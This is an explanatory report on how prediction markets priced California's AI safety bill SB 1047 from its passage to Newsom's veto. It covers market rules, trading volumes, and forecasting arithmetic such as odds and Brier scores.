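# Prediction market pricing of California's SB 1047, from passage to Newsom's veto

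## What was SB 1047, and what was there to forecast?

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, raising concerns about which models it covered, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported.

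While the bill was pending, users of three forecasting websites, Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus, estimated its chances. Manifold and Polymarket users trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and a share's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Metaculus users submit probabilities directly, and the site combines them. The best-known questions on such sites are about elections, which millions of people decide, but by September 2024 whether SB 1047 became law depended on Governor Gavin Newsom, who had not said what he would do.

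### What the bill required

State AI laws of the time mostly dealt with the output of AI systems. Utah required companies to tell consumers that generative AI output was synthetic, and Colorado required developers of high-risk systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 instead dealt with how companies build the models, as Kohler (2024) explained in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary published while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

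The duties applied only to a "covered model", one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill adapted the computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the finished model further for a new purpose, took on the duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. As written, the bill spared start-ups and universities these duties. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought it would hurt them anyway, because few people would build on a model that its maker might have to switch off.

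SB 1047 required a developer to be able to shut down every covered model it controlled. The developer also had to protect the model against unauthorised access and misuse, and take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm. It had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, share the protocol with the state's attorney general and review it each year. Before using or releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance annually. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents, protected whistleblowers, and made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who might be training a covered model. The attorney general could sue for damages or a court order and, in limited circumstances such as actual harm to people or property, for civil penalties.

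Three advocacy groups sponsored Wiener's bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose staff worked on the drafting. *Roll Call*, a page on the legislation-tracking service LegiScan, lists four Democrats and no Republicans as the bill's legislative backers. But party was a poor guide to who wanted it to become law, so a forecaster could infer little from the fact that a Democratic legislature had sent it to a Democratic governor. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did two senior California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. The AI company Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of the changes the company had asked for. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, also supported it.

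### From introduction to the governor's desk

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2024. The vote was 32 to 1, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the 18 June hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That committee sent the bill to the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, which passed it on 2 July. The Appropriations Committee, the last stop before the Assembly floor, passed it on 15 August on the condition that it be substantially amended. The amendments were added to the text on 19 August, and further edits followed on 22 August.

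The August amendments made the bill milder. Earlier drafts would have set up a division inside the state's Government Operations Agency to write guidance and receive developers' certifications. The amended bill dropped the division, gave enforcement to the attorney general, and kept only a nine-member board and a few tasks for the agency, such as updating the compute thresholds. The legislature also removed the criminal penalties for perjury and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. It replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against harm with one of "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. In the same round, it added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning in response to complaints from developers of open models.

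Kohler noted that some safety advocates now thought the bill was a watered-down compromise. The concessions gave forecasters reasons both to raise and to lower its chances. They removed several provisions a governor might have objected to, but Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, which suggested that further concessions would not have changed their position.

The Assembly approved SB 1047 on 28 August by an official tally of 48 to 16. Some accounts give 41 to 9, which was the count before members added late votes. Members may do this by unanimous consent, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists seven late ayes and seven late noes on the bill at the end of that day's record.

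Forty-one votes is the minimum, since a California bill needs a majority of all 80 Assembly members, not just those voting. The first count made the vote look closer than it was, because many supporters added their names within hours. Still, seven Democrats joined nine Republicans in voting no (two Republicans voted yes), and thirteen members who had answered the morning roll call recorded no vote. In Sacramento, not voting is often a polite way to withhold support from a colleague's bill.

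The Assembly had amended the bill, so it had to return to the Senate, which approved the changes on 29 August with about 30 votes in favor and 9 against. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May.

### Sign, veto, or do nothing

Newsom had until 30 September to act, according to Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He could sign the bill, veto it and return it to the Senate with a message, or do nothing, in which case it would become law without his signature. California has no equivalent of the pocket veto, by which a US president can sometimes kill a bill through inaction. Newsom did not have to announce his decision early, and the news could come on any day of the month.

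In theory, the legislature could still have made the bill law by overriding a veto, which takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. In the August votes, the bill reached that threshold in the Senate but fell six votes short in the Assembly. Some of the thirteen Assembly members who did not vote might have made up the difference, but the main obstacle was that the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979.

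AB 374, a bill on cannabis cafés, illustrates how firm the habit of letting vetoes stand is. It passed the Assembly by 66 to 9 and the Senate by 34 to 3, far above two thirds in both, and Newsom vetoed it in October 2023. According to LegiPlex, another legislative tracker, the veto was on the Assembly's agenda from 3 January 2024 until 1 February, when it was removed without an override. SB 1047 had weaker majorities, and lawmakers had finished their regular session for the year on 31 August, so traders could treat a veto as final. After Newsom vetoed the bill, LegiScan listed it as awaiting the Senate's consideration, but this was a formal status with no real prospect of a vote.

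That leaves two uncertain steps for the whole life of the bill, passage and the governor's decision. The price of the bill becoming law, here called the enactment price, has to cover both until the legislature has acted:

chance of enactment = chance of passage × chance that the governor lets it become law, given passage

Suppose traders think the bill has an 80% chance of passing the legislature and, if it passes, a 50% chance of getting the governor's approval. The enactment price should be 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. If the legislature then passes the bill, the price should rise to 50% even if traders learn nothing new about Newsom. From 29 August onward, the probability of passage was 100%, so the enactment price was a direct estimate of what he would do.

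### Why a 46-cent share means 46%

A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A No share does the reverse, so when Yes costs 46 cents, No costs about 54. A trader who believes the bill has a 60% chance values a Yes share at 60 cents and expects to make 14 cents by buying it at 46. Another who believes it has a 30% chance values a No share at 70 cents and expects to make 16 cents by buying it at 54. Only someone who believes the chance is exactly 46% expects no profit from either share. Buying Yes raises its price and buying No lowers it, until the two balance.

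The balance depends on money as well as opinion. Suppose a market has only two traders, one with $300 who believes 60% and one with $700 who believes 40%. If both size their bets by the Kelly rule, a formula that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money, their orders match at the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46. The market can therefore settle at 46% even though neither trader believes 46%, and calling that price a probability is a convention, though usually a good one. In real markets, fees and the cost of tying up money until the question closes also keep some traders from correcting small errors, and when trading is thin, one stubborn person with a lot of money can hold the price away from everyone else's opinion.

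### How the three sites produce their numbers

People on Manifold trade in a play currency called mana, and new users get some free. Anyone can open a question, and its creator normally resolves it. Traders don't need to find a partner because they can always buy from an automated market maker. In its simplest form, the market maker holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total. If the pool holds 100 of each, the price is 50%. When a trader spends 10 mana on Yes, the market maker turns the mana into 10 Yes and 10 No shares and adds them to the pool, making 110 of each. It then gives the trader Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000, which leaves 110 No and about 91 Yes. The trader gets about 19 Yes shares, and the price rises to 110 / 201, or roughly 55%. In a pool ten times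 as large, the same purchase would move the price by about half a point. How far a Manifold price moves on a piece of news therefore depends partly on how much mana is in the pool.

Manifold also hosts mirror markets, which copy a question from Metaculus and follow its resolution. Their prices are easy to mistake for Metaculus forecasts, but Manifold traders set them.

Polymarket traders bet with USDC, a cryptocurrency that its issuer keeps at one US dollar. An order book matches them with each other. When one person offers 46 cents for a Yes share and another offers 54 cents for a No share, the exchange takes their combined dollar and issues one share of each kind. Whoever holds the winning share when the market resolves collects the dollar. Because traders can lose money, they have a reason to do research and to stay out when they know nothing. In 2024, however, the site was officially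 closed to US residents under a 2022 settlement with the federal derivatives regulator, so lobbyists and legislative staff in Sacramento, who might have known most about Newsom's thinking, had no lawful way to trade there.

Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading shares at a price. They can revise their forecasts at any time, and the site scores them on accuracy once staff resolve the question. The headline figure, the community prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five equally recent forecasts are 20, 35, 40, 45 and 90%, the community prediction is 40%, and it would still be 40% if the most optimistic user went from 90 to 99%. On a trading site, that user could have moved the price by buying more shares. A median is harder for one person to distort, but this also means that one person with useful information has little effect on it.

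What these figures mean depends on each question's resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it pays out as Yes or No. If Newsom let the bill become law without his signature, a question about whether it would become law would pay out as Yes, but a question about whether he would sign it would pay out as No.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and Brier scores

Three pieces of arithmetic help in reading a price history. Odds restate a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A price of 46% gives odds of

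0.46 / 0.54 ≈ 0.85,

or 0.85 to 1 in favour of the bill.

Odds are convenient because new evidence acts on them by multiplication. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the bill is going to become law, divided by the probability of seeing it if a veto is coming. Say that Newsom makes a sceptical remark about the bill, and that such a remark is half as likely from a governor who will let it through as from one who will veto it. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the new odds are

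0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43, which is a probability of 0.43 / 1.43 ≈ 30%.

One can also run the calculation in reverse to judge whether traders reacted reasonably to a remark. If the price falls from 46% to 30% after the remark, and nothing else has happened, traders have in effect treated it as twice as likely to come from a governor who will veto the bill as from one who will sign it.

The Brier score grades a forecast after the event. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. SB 1047 did not become law, and a forecast of 46% therefore scores

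(0.46 − 0)² ≈ 0.21.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a forecast of 46% did only slightly better. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01, but if Newsom had signed the bill, it would have scored 0.81. With only one bill to grade, a good score may reflect judgement or luck.

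## What exactly did each market ask, and how much trading stood behind it?

Two sites can show different prices because their traders disagree about what Newsom will do, or only because their payout rules differ. Five market questions matter for the price history of SB 1047, and the differences between their rules could have changed who got paid.

The oldest market with a known date is Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who favoured the bill, announced on 14 February in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024) that he had created it, and it stayed open until the veto. Another user created Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, which had three possible answers. Polymarket also had a contract on the bill, and Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trading, keeps the contract's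 rules and trading totals. The fourth question was Metaculus's *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?*, and the fifth was Manifold's mirror of it.

In the table, Ṁ stands for mana, and a dash marks a figure missing from the saved copies of these pages.

| Question | What counted as Yes | Opened | Deadline | Traders | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market (Mowshowitz) | The bill becomes law in substantively similar form | By 14 February 2024 | End of the legislative session, later if it ran late | Play money: –; cash-prize version: 103 | Play money: –; cash-prize version: 5,994 sweepcash |
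| Manifold, sign, veto or lapse | Three answers, one of which pays out | By 20 September | 30 September for Newsom's decision | 35 (on 20 September) | Ṁ23,000 (on 20 September) |
| Polymarket, from Struct | The bill is law by the deadline | Before the Assembly vote of 28 August | 30 September, 11:59 pm Pacific time | 519 | $554,000 in 3,360 transactions |
| Metaculus | The legislature passes the bill and the governor signs it | – | Before 1 October | – | No trading on this site |
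| Manifold, mirror of Metaculus | Same as Metaculus | By 20 September | Before 1 October | 28 | Ṁ33,000 |

### A law without a signature

The Metaculus question's title asked whether SB 1047 would "be enacted", but its criteria, which Manifold reproduces on the mirror's page, required the governor to sign it. Under a literal reading of the criteria, the question would have resolved No if Newsom had let the bill become law without his signature. Metaculus staff might have followed the title instead, but forecasters could not count on that.

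Manifold's small market *Will SB 1047 become law?* had the same mismatch. It combined the bill's fate with the release of Meta's Llama 4 model, and the half about the bill also required a signature. Some authors did plan for a bill becoming law without a signature. In Manifold's *Will California require cars to warn drivers for excessive speeding?*, about another Wiener bill then awaiting Newsom's decision, the author wrote that this would count as Yes.

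On 20 September, traders in the three-way market put the chance of Newsom signing the bill at 17% and of it becoming law without his signature at 6%. Together, those prices gave the bill a 23% chance of becoming law, about a quarter of which came from an outcome that did not meet Metaculus's literal terms. The three-way market also covered the remote possibility of a partial veto. If Newsom struck out some parts and the rest survived, one of the two non-veto answers would win.

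Polymarket's rule required the bill to become law, so in principle a lapse counted as Yes. But the contract's cut-off was 11:59 pm on 30 September, and Newsom had until the end of that day to act, so a lapse would have become certain only about a minute after the cut-off. The rules did not cover this case, and a trader holding Yes shares might have had to argue for a payout.

After the veto, the Polymarket contract stayed open until 30 September in case the legislature overrode the governor. An override was very unlikely. Mowshowitz had written in *AI #78* in August that "they never override a veto". The last trades that Struct lists put Yes at a tenth of a cent, or one chance in a thousand.

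### A different bill under the same number

Mowshowitz opened his market on the February draft of the bill, which the legislature later changed a great deal. His criteria required the final law to be "substantively similar". He expected to accept smaller changes, but would not count a bill "gutted so much that it now essentially does nothing". Anyone buying Yes was therefore betting both that the bill would become law and that Mowshowitz, who would resolve the market, would judge it similar enough.

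The second risk looked small after the August amendments. Mowshowitz called the new version "still a highly useful bill", so he would have had trouble declaring it gutted later.

Another market, Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law*, would resolve Yes only if the bill was signed and the law contained a "kill switch". The market's creator believed that SB 1047 would require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a large model, which would in effect ban open release. On 23 August the creator confirmed that the market would resolve No if the law did not reach modified copies outside the developer's control. Commenters pointed out that the duty covered only models the developer controlled, and that this had also been true of the original draft. No was therefore almost certain to win whatever Newsom did, and one trader offered to buy No shares at up to 95%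 of their full value. Reading the price of about 5% as the chance of a signature would badly misjudge what people thought of the bill's prospects.

Mowshowitz's deadline was also imprecise. He asked whether the bill would become law "by the time the legislative session ends". The regular session ended a month before Newsom had to decide, so a strict reader could have argued at the start of September that the market should resolve No. Traders instead went by the governor's deadline, and the market resolved on 29 September, the day of the veto.

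### Half a million dollars of turnover

Struct's totals for the Polymarket contract average about $1,070 and six or seven transactions per trader. The market was small by Polymarket's standards, though not tiny. Two weeks before the veto, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) gave running totals of $910 million for the site's presidential market, $5 million for the World Series and $141,000 for the bird flu epidemic. The SB 1047 market finished at about four times the bird flu figure and one ninth of the World Series figure.

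Volume is also a poor measure of how much thought went into a price. It counts the same dollar again each time someone trades with it, and it includes trades made when the result was no longer in doubt. The largest trade in Struct's list of the last 25 entries, for example, added thousands to the volume but almost nothing to anyone's knowledge of the bill. One account bought 3,348 No shares at 99.8 cents each, paying about $3,341 for shares that would soon return $3,348, a gain of less than seven dollars.

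The total of 3,360 transactions may overstate the number of separate deals. Struct lists the two sides of a deal separately, and a large order filled in pieces takes up several lines. Matching buyers with sellers by the number of shares reduces the last 25 entries to ten deals, seven of which involved the same account. If the total was counted the same way, there were perhaps half as many deals, or fewer.

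On Manifold, a few traders had much of the influence over the price. A user of the forum LessWrong posted the question *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?* and tagged the three users with the largest No positions: Ryan Greenblatt, Eric Neyman and Neel Nanda. One trader replied that he put the chance of a veto at about 60% and that his Manifold position was "in large part an emotional hedge", meaning a bet on the outcome one fears, so that bad news at least brings some winnings. He wrote that he would otherwise have bet much less in the same direction. His purchases therefore pushed the price further toward a veto than his opinion alone would have, and nobody could have separated the two effects by looking at the price.

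### Mana and sweepcash

The main Manifold market had two prices, one in mana, which is play money, and one in sweepcash, whose winnings traders could redeem for real money. Manifold's staff chose which questions also got a sweepcash version. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, the two versions shared a page, a description and a comment thread, but their trades were separate. Nobody could convert mana into sweepcash. A question's author resolved the mana version and Manifold's staff resolved the sweepcash version, so the staff did not have to follow Mowshowitz's view of what counted as gutted.

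The cash-prize version was open only to US residents in 46 states, including California. A legislative aide in Sacramento, who couldn't trade on Polymarket, could compete for a cash prize on Manifold after verifying their identity. But there was little to win. Manifold's page for this version shows 103 traders and a volume of 5,994 sweepcash, or about 58 per trader.

Those two figures, the totals at the top of the page, cover only the cash-prize version of the market. The individual trades and profits are almost certainly in mana, even though the first saved copy of the page marks them all with the sweepcash symbol. One purchase of No appears as 45,192 sweepcash in that copy and as 45,192 mana in a second. A top trader's listed profit of 54,124 is also nine times the sweepcash that changed hands.

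Although the play-money market's total volume is missing, it was clearly much larger than Manifold's mirror market on the bill. The purchase of 45,192 mana alone exceeds the mirror's entire volume. The buyer commented only "F", internet shorthand for condolences, and the comment appears among others on the veto, so this trade too was probably made after news of the veto. The top five traders in the play-money market made about 175,000 mana in total. The top five on the mirror made about 2,600, and the most successful of them made 880, less than the 1,000 mana Manifold was offering new users.

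### Four prices on 20 September

A copy of the three-way market's page from 20 September 2024 allows a direct comparison, because Manifold listed the current prices of related questions beside it. Four markets gave a figure for the bill's chances of becoming law:

- Three-way market: 17% (sign) + 6% (lapse) = 23%
- Main market: 26%
- Separate market on a veto: 100% − 75% = 25%
- Mirror of the Metaculus question: 23%

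The four prices are within three points of each other, which at least shows that none of them was a stale price from a forgotten market. The agreement also suggests that traders understood the rules well enough to price a lapse as a way for the bill to become law.

Arbitrage explains part of the agreement between the markets' prices. A trader who bought a Sign share for 17, a Lapse share for 6 and a No share in the main market for 74 would spend 97. One of the three would pay 100 whatever Newsom did: the first if he signed the bill, the second if he let it lapse into law, and the third if he vetoed it. The trader would therefore make 3 in every case. Purchases like these push the prices together, but with only 3 to gain on 97, few people would bother to close the rest of the gap.

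The mirror matches less well than it seems to, because its literal terms did not count a lapse. Its 23% should therefore be compared with the 17% for a signature. A trader who relied on the literal wording could have bought Sign for 17 and No on the mirror for 77, spending 94 to collect 100. That gap remained on 20 September. Perhaps traders expected Metaculus to count a lapse anyway, or had not read the criteria closely. With 28 traders and play money at stake, it's also possible that nobody cared enough to correct it.

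As confirmation that 23 to 26% was the right range, the agreement is weak. All four markets were on Manifold, where the same users could trade in each, and anyone who opened one page saw the prices of the others. How much this matters depends on how far the errors overlap. Imagine four estimates that each tend to miss by 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the four tends to miss by only 5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, which is a made-up but plausible figure for markets that share traders, the average misses by

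10 × √((1 + 3 × 0.9) / 4) ≈ 9.6 points.

The second, third and fourth markets then add almost no information to the first. If Manifold's users had shared a wrong idea about Newsom, all four prices would have been wrong.

Nor does the mirror bring in an outside opinion, since its 23% is a Manifold price and not Metaculus's community prediction.

### What is left of the price histories

We can't read a complete price history for any of the five questions. The sites showed price histories as interactive charts, and the saved copies include only the text around them. For Metaculus, the title and outcome survive, but no community prediction does for any date. The copies of the main Manifold market were saved after the veto and include the comments but no earlier prices. The best direct evidence is the page from 20 September, which covers only one day.

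The readable Polymarket trades all come from the very end, when No already cost at least 99.8 cents. Earlier prices survive only where people wrote them down. For example, Mowshowitz reports a fall from 46% to 20% on 17 September in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, but doesn't give the hour. The LessWrong question includes a rounded figure of "~50%" for a veto, with no time attached.

Prices that reach us this way are a biased sample, because people mention a price when it has just jumped or when they think it is wrong, and seldom during quiet weeks. Researchers could still build a fuller series, since Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain and Manifold lets programmers download its users' bets.

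## How did the price respond to the votes, amendments and opposition letters before September?

While the bill was still in the legislature, its enactment price depended on how likely traders thought it was to pass and how likely they thought Newsom was to let it become law if it did. If they put Newsom's likelihood at 50%, a vote that raised the chance of passage from 80% to 100% would raise the price from 40% to 50%. A smaller rise would mean that traders had become more pessimistic about him. For example, if the price rose to only 45% on the day of the final vote, they would now be giving Newsom a 45% chance of letting the bill become law, down from 50%.

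A single price can't show which estimate changed. A figure of 40% also fits a 50% chance of passage and an 80% chance of Newsom's consent. A second market, on whether Newsom would veto the bill, would separate the two, provided it paid out as No if the bill died in the legislature. Call the chance of passage p, and the chance that the governor then lets the bill become law g. The two prices are

enactment price = p × g

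veto price = p × (1 − g)

The enactment and veto prices add up to p, and the enactment price divided by p is g. If both prices are 40%, p is 80% and g is 50%. On 20 September, the prices of Manifold's veto market and its main market added up to 101%, close to the 100% expected for a bill that had already passed. If the veto market was open in August, the two markets' trading records would give daily estimates of p and g.

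A conditional market, which normally cancels every trade if its condition fails, would have been simpler still. Manifold's users knew the format. One participant in *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop be raised before 2030?*, a side question about the bill, defended the format by arguing that traders would otherwise "have to weigh the probability that the bill passes". No market of this kind on Newsom's decision has been found.

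The two estimates also depend on each other. In August Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the bill's fate would "come down to one person", Newsom, who was "not telling". Mowshowitz thought the bill would almost certainly become law if Newsom wanted it, and probably wouldn't reach his desk if he let it be known that he didn't. On that view, the bill's passage would be evidence of what Newsom wanted.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that Newsom wants the bill, and that it is sure to pass if he does. In the other 60% of cases he doesn't want it, and in a third of those cases legislative leaders find out and drop it. The bill then passes in 40 + 40 = 80% of cases, and Newsom wants it in half of those. The price rises from 40% to 50% on passage, as in the first example, but here the whole rise comes from news about Newsom. Nobody could tell the two situations apart from prices alone, even with a complete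 record.

### The direction of each event

No dated price from before September has turned up for any of the bill's markets. Mowshowitz gave no opening price when he announced his market in February, and he quoted no price in his newsletter six months later. It is therefore impossible to say whether or how far the price moved after any of the events below, but one can still work out which estimate each event should have changed, and in which direction.

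| Date in 2024 | Event | Chance of passage | Chance that Newsom lets it become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | Up | Little change |
| June to early August | Industry campaign against it | Down | Down |
| 15 August | Members of Congress ask Newsom for a veto | Slightly down | Down |
| 15 August | Assembly committee amends and passes it | Up | Up |
| Mid-August | Pelosi opposes it | Slightly down | Down |
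| Late August | Anthropic writes to Newsom | Slightly up | Up |
| Late August | OpenAI opposes it | Slightly down | Down |
| 26 August | Elon Musk supports it | Slightly up | Unclear |
| 28–29 August | Assembly and Senate pass the final text | Up to 100% | Unclear |

### From the Senate vote to the summer campaign

In the spring, traders did not yet know who would oppose the bill. Scott Alexander wrote Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* while the Senate was considering the bill. As far as he could tell, OpenAI and the other big laboratories had taken no position, and he couldn't guess what position they would take. Alexander supported the bill and offered to bet with people who disagreed. The bets he listed all concerned what would happen if it passed, such as whether any big AI company would leave California, and he gave no odds on passage itself.

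The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, which removed one way it could fail. If traders had given it a 90% chance in the Senate and, after that, an 80% chance in the rest of the legislature, the vote would have raised its chance of passage from 72% to 80%. If they had also given Newsom a 50% chance of signing it, the enactment price would have risen from 36% to 40%. The near-unanimous margin may have raised the price a little further, because such a bill looked unlikely to fail in an Assembly that the same party controlled. But senators were voting on a draft that could still change. Traders could also learn little about Newsom's views from the vote, and his remarks that month were a better guide.

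Opponents were thinking about Newsom's role early. On 19 June, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), a question-and-answer piece for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that "one signature" from him could make the bill law if the Assembly passed it in August. The piece described the bill as holding developers liable for what other people did with their models. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the bill's most active opponents, so a trader would have learned less from the piece's account of the bill than from its date, which showed that the opposition campaign had begun two months before the Assembly was due to vote.

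Opposition had not visibly slowed SB 1047 by 15 July, when Fortune (2024) reported that the bill had so far "moved swiftly towards becoming law". By 9 August, according to the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, the bill's opponents had "landed some hits" with an op-ed by Fei-Fei Li and a letter from Zoe Lofgren, who told Wiener that the bill "would not be good for our state". Transformer added that Li had not disclosed a conflict of interest involving her new AI company. The attacks could have lowered the estimated chances of both passage and signature, since the Assembly had yet to vote and Newsom was as likely as any legislator to hear about them.

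### Opposite news on 15 August

On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed. The request was unusual because the legislature had not finished with the bill. Because the letter was addressed to the governor, it was mainly relevant to the second estimate, though Assembly Democrats could also take it as permission to vote no.

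The same day, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which could have stopped the bill, amended and passed it. Supporters hadn't taken passage for granted and were still asking the public for help in appeals such as *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The committee's decision should have raised the chance of passage, and the milder text could also have made Newsom more likely to sign. If the price barely moved that day, that wouldn't mean the news was unimportant, because the amendments might have pushed the price up by several points and the letter pulled it back down.

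Many of the changes came from Anthropic, as Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047*. The company had written to the committee's chair that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it, according to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter. Mowshowitz then compared the amendments with the company's letter in his own newsletter. He found that the legislature had granted three of six major requests in full and two for the most part, but had refused to drop the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. Of nine minor requests, it granted five and part of three others, but it would not extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

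Some sceptics changed their minds. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said that successive amendments had resolved his two main concerns, but he did not endorse the bill. Samuel Hammond, who had thought an earlier version went too far, called the new one "a very reasonable bill". The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a supporter, wrote that the weakening of the bill "broke my heart" but that he still backed it.

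Mowshowitz thought the amended bill was more likely to pass. The evidence that it also had a better chance with Newsom is weaker. Buterin and Hammond were commentators, while Lofgren, a California Democrat like Newsom, still opposed the bill. She agreed that it was "considerably better than it was before" but said the legislature should not pass it in that form. Six days after the committee vote, LexisNexis' *AI Doomsday Bill in CA, Possible Wave of Biological Privacy Laws* (2024) cautioned that the bill might not become law even if it passed, because Newsom was wary of it.

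Polling offered some hope for both steps. The AI Safety Newsletter cited 82% support among California voters for the bill's core provisions. Traders had reason to discount that figure, because the political arm of the newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of the bill's sponsors, and because people who agree with a pollster's summary of a technical bill may not care much whether the governor signs it.

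### Pelosi's statement and the risk of counting twice

Nancy Pelosi came out against SB 1047 in mid-August, before the amended text was available. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful". Pelosi had no vote in the California legislature, so her statement could affect passage only by swaying Assembly Democrats. It was mainly relevant to Newsom's decision, and traders later argued about how much her opinion mattered to him.

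Mowshowitz, who reproduced Pelosi's statement in full, pointed out that it named no provision she wanted changed. She relied instead on other people's judgement, citing Lofgren's concerns, the letter to Newsom signed by Representatives Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, and Li's warning that the bill would stifle innovation. Wiener answered that Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, that he had accepted a lot of criticism, and that California had often legislated before Congress.

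The overlap matters for anyone updating a forecast. Suppose a trader starts at even odds on Newsom and treats each of four items (Li's op-ed, Lofgren's letter, the joint letter to the governor and Pelosi's statement) as having a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If the four are independent, the new odds are

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or a probability of about 29%.

If the later three only repeat the first, the odds fall to 0.8 and the probability to about 44%. The right estimate is probably between the two. Pelosi added little to the argument against the bill, but her opposition could still make signing it politically harder.

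The closest thing to odds in Mowshowitz's newsletter that week is a joke by Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer he quoted, that the rationalists (the online community around the forum LessWrong) now had "a decent shot of overpowering Nancy Pelosi". Mowshowitz replied that this was absurd, because most of the software industry was not on the other side and Pelosi was not seriously involved. "A decent shot" could mean 30% or 60%, so the remark is too vague to use in place of a price.

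### Letters that traders could half expect

In the week after the committee vote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the letter wasn't an endorsement. It was still valuable to supporters, because a company the bill would regulate was telling the governor it could accept the rules. The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the letter might decide whether the bill survived.

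How far such a letter should move a price depends on how much traders expected it. Anthropic had already received most of what it asked for, and Mowshowitz had publicly urged it to support the bill. Suppose traders thought there was a 70% chance of a favourable letter. They put Newsom's chance of letting the bill become law at 53% if the letter came and at 43% if it didn't. Before the letter, their estimate was

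0.70 × 53 + 0.30 × 43 = 50%.

The favourable letter then raises the estimate by only three points, whereas silence or opposition would have lowered it by seven. If the chance of passage is 90%, the enactment price rises by 2.7 points, and a few ordinary trades in a small market could hide that change.

OpenAI's opposition, announced at about the same time, was also partly predictable. The journalist Dylan Matthews joked that he was shocked to hear of Silicon Valley companies opposing an attempt to regulate their products. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for AI regulation in May 2023, as Fortune recalled, so the opposition was news to any trader who had believed him. In its four-page letter, the company argued that rules for the most advanced models belonged at the federal level and asked for no specific change to the bill, so further amendments were unlikely to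 win it over.

OpenAI also supported AB 3211, a California bill that would have required labels on AI-generated content. Some observers suspected that the company hoped to give Newsom an alternative to SB 1047 that he could sign if he felt pressure to act on AI, which could make him less likely to sign SB 1047. Nobody produced evidence that this was OpenAI's plan.

Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, announced on 26 August at 3:59 pm Pacific time that California "should probably pass" the bill, though he described it as "a tough call". His support was awkward for opponents who said the bill would cripple AI companies, because xAI trained large models of its own. Its effect on Newsom is harder to guess. Musk had often clashed with Wiener and was backing Donald Trump for president, so his approval may have been of little use to a Democratic governor. Because the announcement's timing is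 known to the minute, it is easier to compare with the trading records.

### Certain passage, uncertain governor

By the last week of August, people following the bill were already thinking about the governor's decision. In *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast from that week, host Nathan Labenz expected a final vote within days. He had once considered withdrawing his support because an earlier draft gave a state board too much power, but he now said, "If I were the governor, I would sign the bill."

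The more traders already expected the bill to pass, the less the votes of 28 and 29 August could raise the price. If they had put the chance of passage at 90%, its passing would have raised the enactment price by a ninth, for example from 45% to 50%. For a larger rise, traders would also have had to think Newsom was more likely to sign.

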